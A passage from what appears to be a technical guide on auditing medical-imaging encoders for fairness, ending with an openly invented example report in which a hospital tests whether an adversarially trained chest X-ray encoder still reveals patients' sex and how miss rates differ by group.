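On PAPILA, which has only 420 eyes, fine-tuning nearly doubled the correlation with age but barely changed the AUC, so checking the AUC alone would have missed the problem. On ODIR-5K, which has 6,713 eyes, fine-tuning improved the AUC substantially, and the improvement held among people of similar age. The datasets differ in size and in how strongly age predicts the diagnosis, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

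Sharma did not remove age from RETFound before fine-tuning it, so these results don't show how quickly fine-tuning would undo a removal. Both measures need only the classifier's scores, the diagnoses and the patients' ages, so a hospital can use them to monitor a purchased system without access to its embeddings.

### An invented example report

The encoder and all the numbers in this example are invented. A hospital has trained a SimCLR encoder on its chest X-rays, using an adversary to remove information about sex. It wants to use the frozen embeddings for three diagnoses and send them to an outside company. The hospital set the limits before running the tests. Each gap is the difference between men and women in the share of ill patients whose illness is missed.

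| Check | Limit | Without adversary | With adversary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Best new probe for sex, balanced accuracy | 60% | 95% | 71% | Fail |
| 2. Missed effusions, men and women | Neither rises by over 2 points | 14% and 20% | 15% and 16% | Pass |
| 3. Gap for effusion, enlarged heart and collapsed lung | 4 points each | 6, 5 and 3 | 1, 2 and 4 | Pass |
| 4. Missed effusions, women over 70 | 20% | 13 of 50 (26%) | 12 of 50 (24%) | Undecided |
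| 5. Effusion gap at a second hospital | 4 points | 9 | 3 | Pass |
| 6. Effusion gap after fine-tuning | 4 points | 7 | 6 | Fail |

The linear probe scored 52% with the adversary, so the hospital would have passed the first check if it had used only that probe. The 71% came from a neural network. By the earlier bound, a recipient could use that network to make decisions with a demographic parity gap of 42 points between the sexes.

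The hospital also ran the matched test on the encoder trained without the adversary. Erasing sex and age lowered the AUC for effusion by 0.012, but the excess drop after matching was zero. The hospital therefore found no evidence that removing sex would also remove signs of effusion, although the test could have missed a small overlap.

The fourth check is inconclusive because the 95% interval for the miss rate among women over 70 runs from about 12% to 36%. If their true miss rate is 16%, like that of women overall, the hospital needs data on roughly 320 ill women over 70 to bring the upper end of the interval down to 20%.

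The report supports using the frozen embeddings inside the hospital to diagnose an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung, provided the hospital also checks combined groups for those diagnoses. It shouldn't use them for effusion until it has more data on older women. The hospital also shouldn't send the embeddings to the company on the promise that they hide sex, and it shouldn't use the fine-tuned version. If it needs fine-tuning, it can keep the adversary in the training loss and then repeat all six checks.
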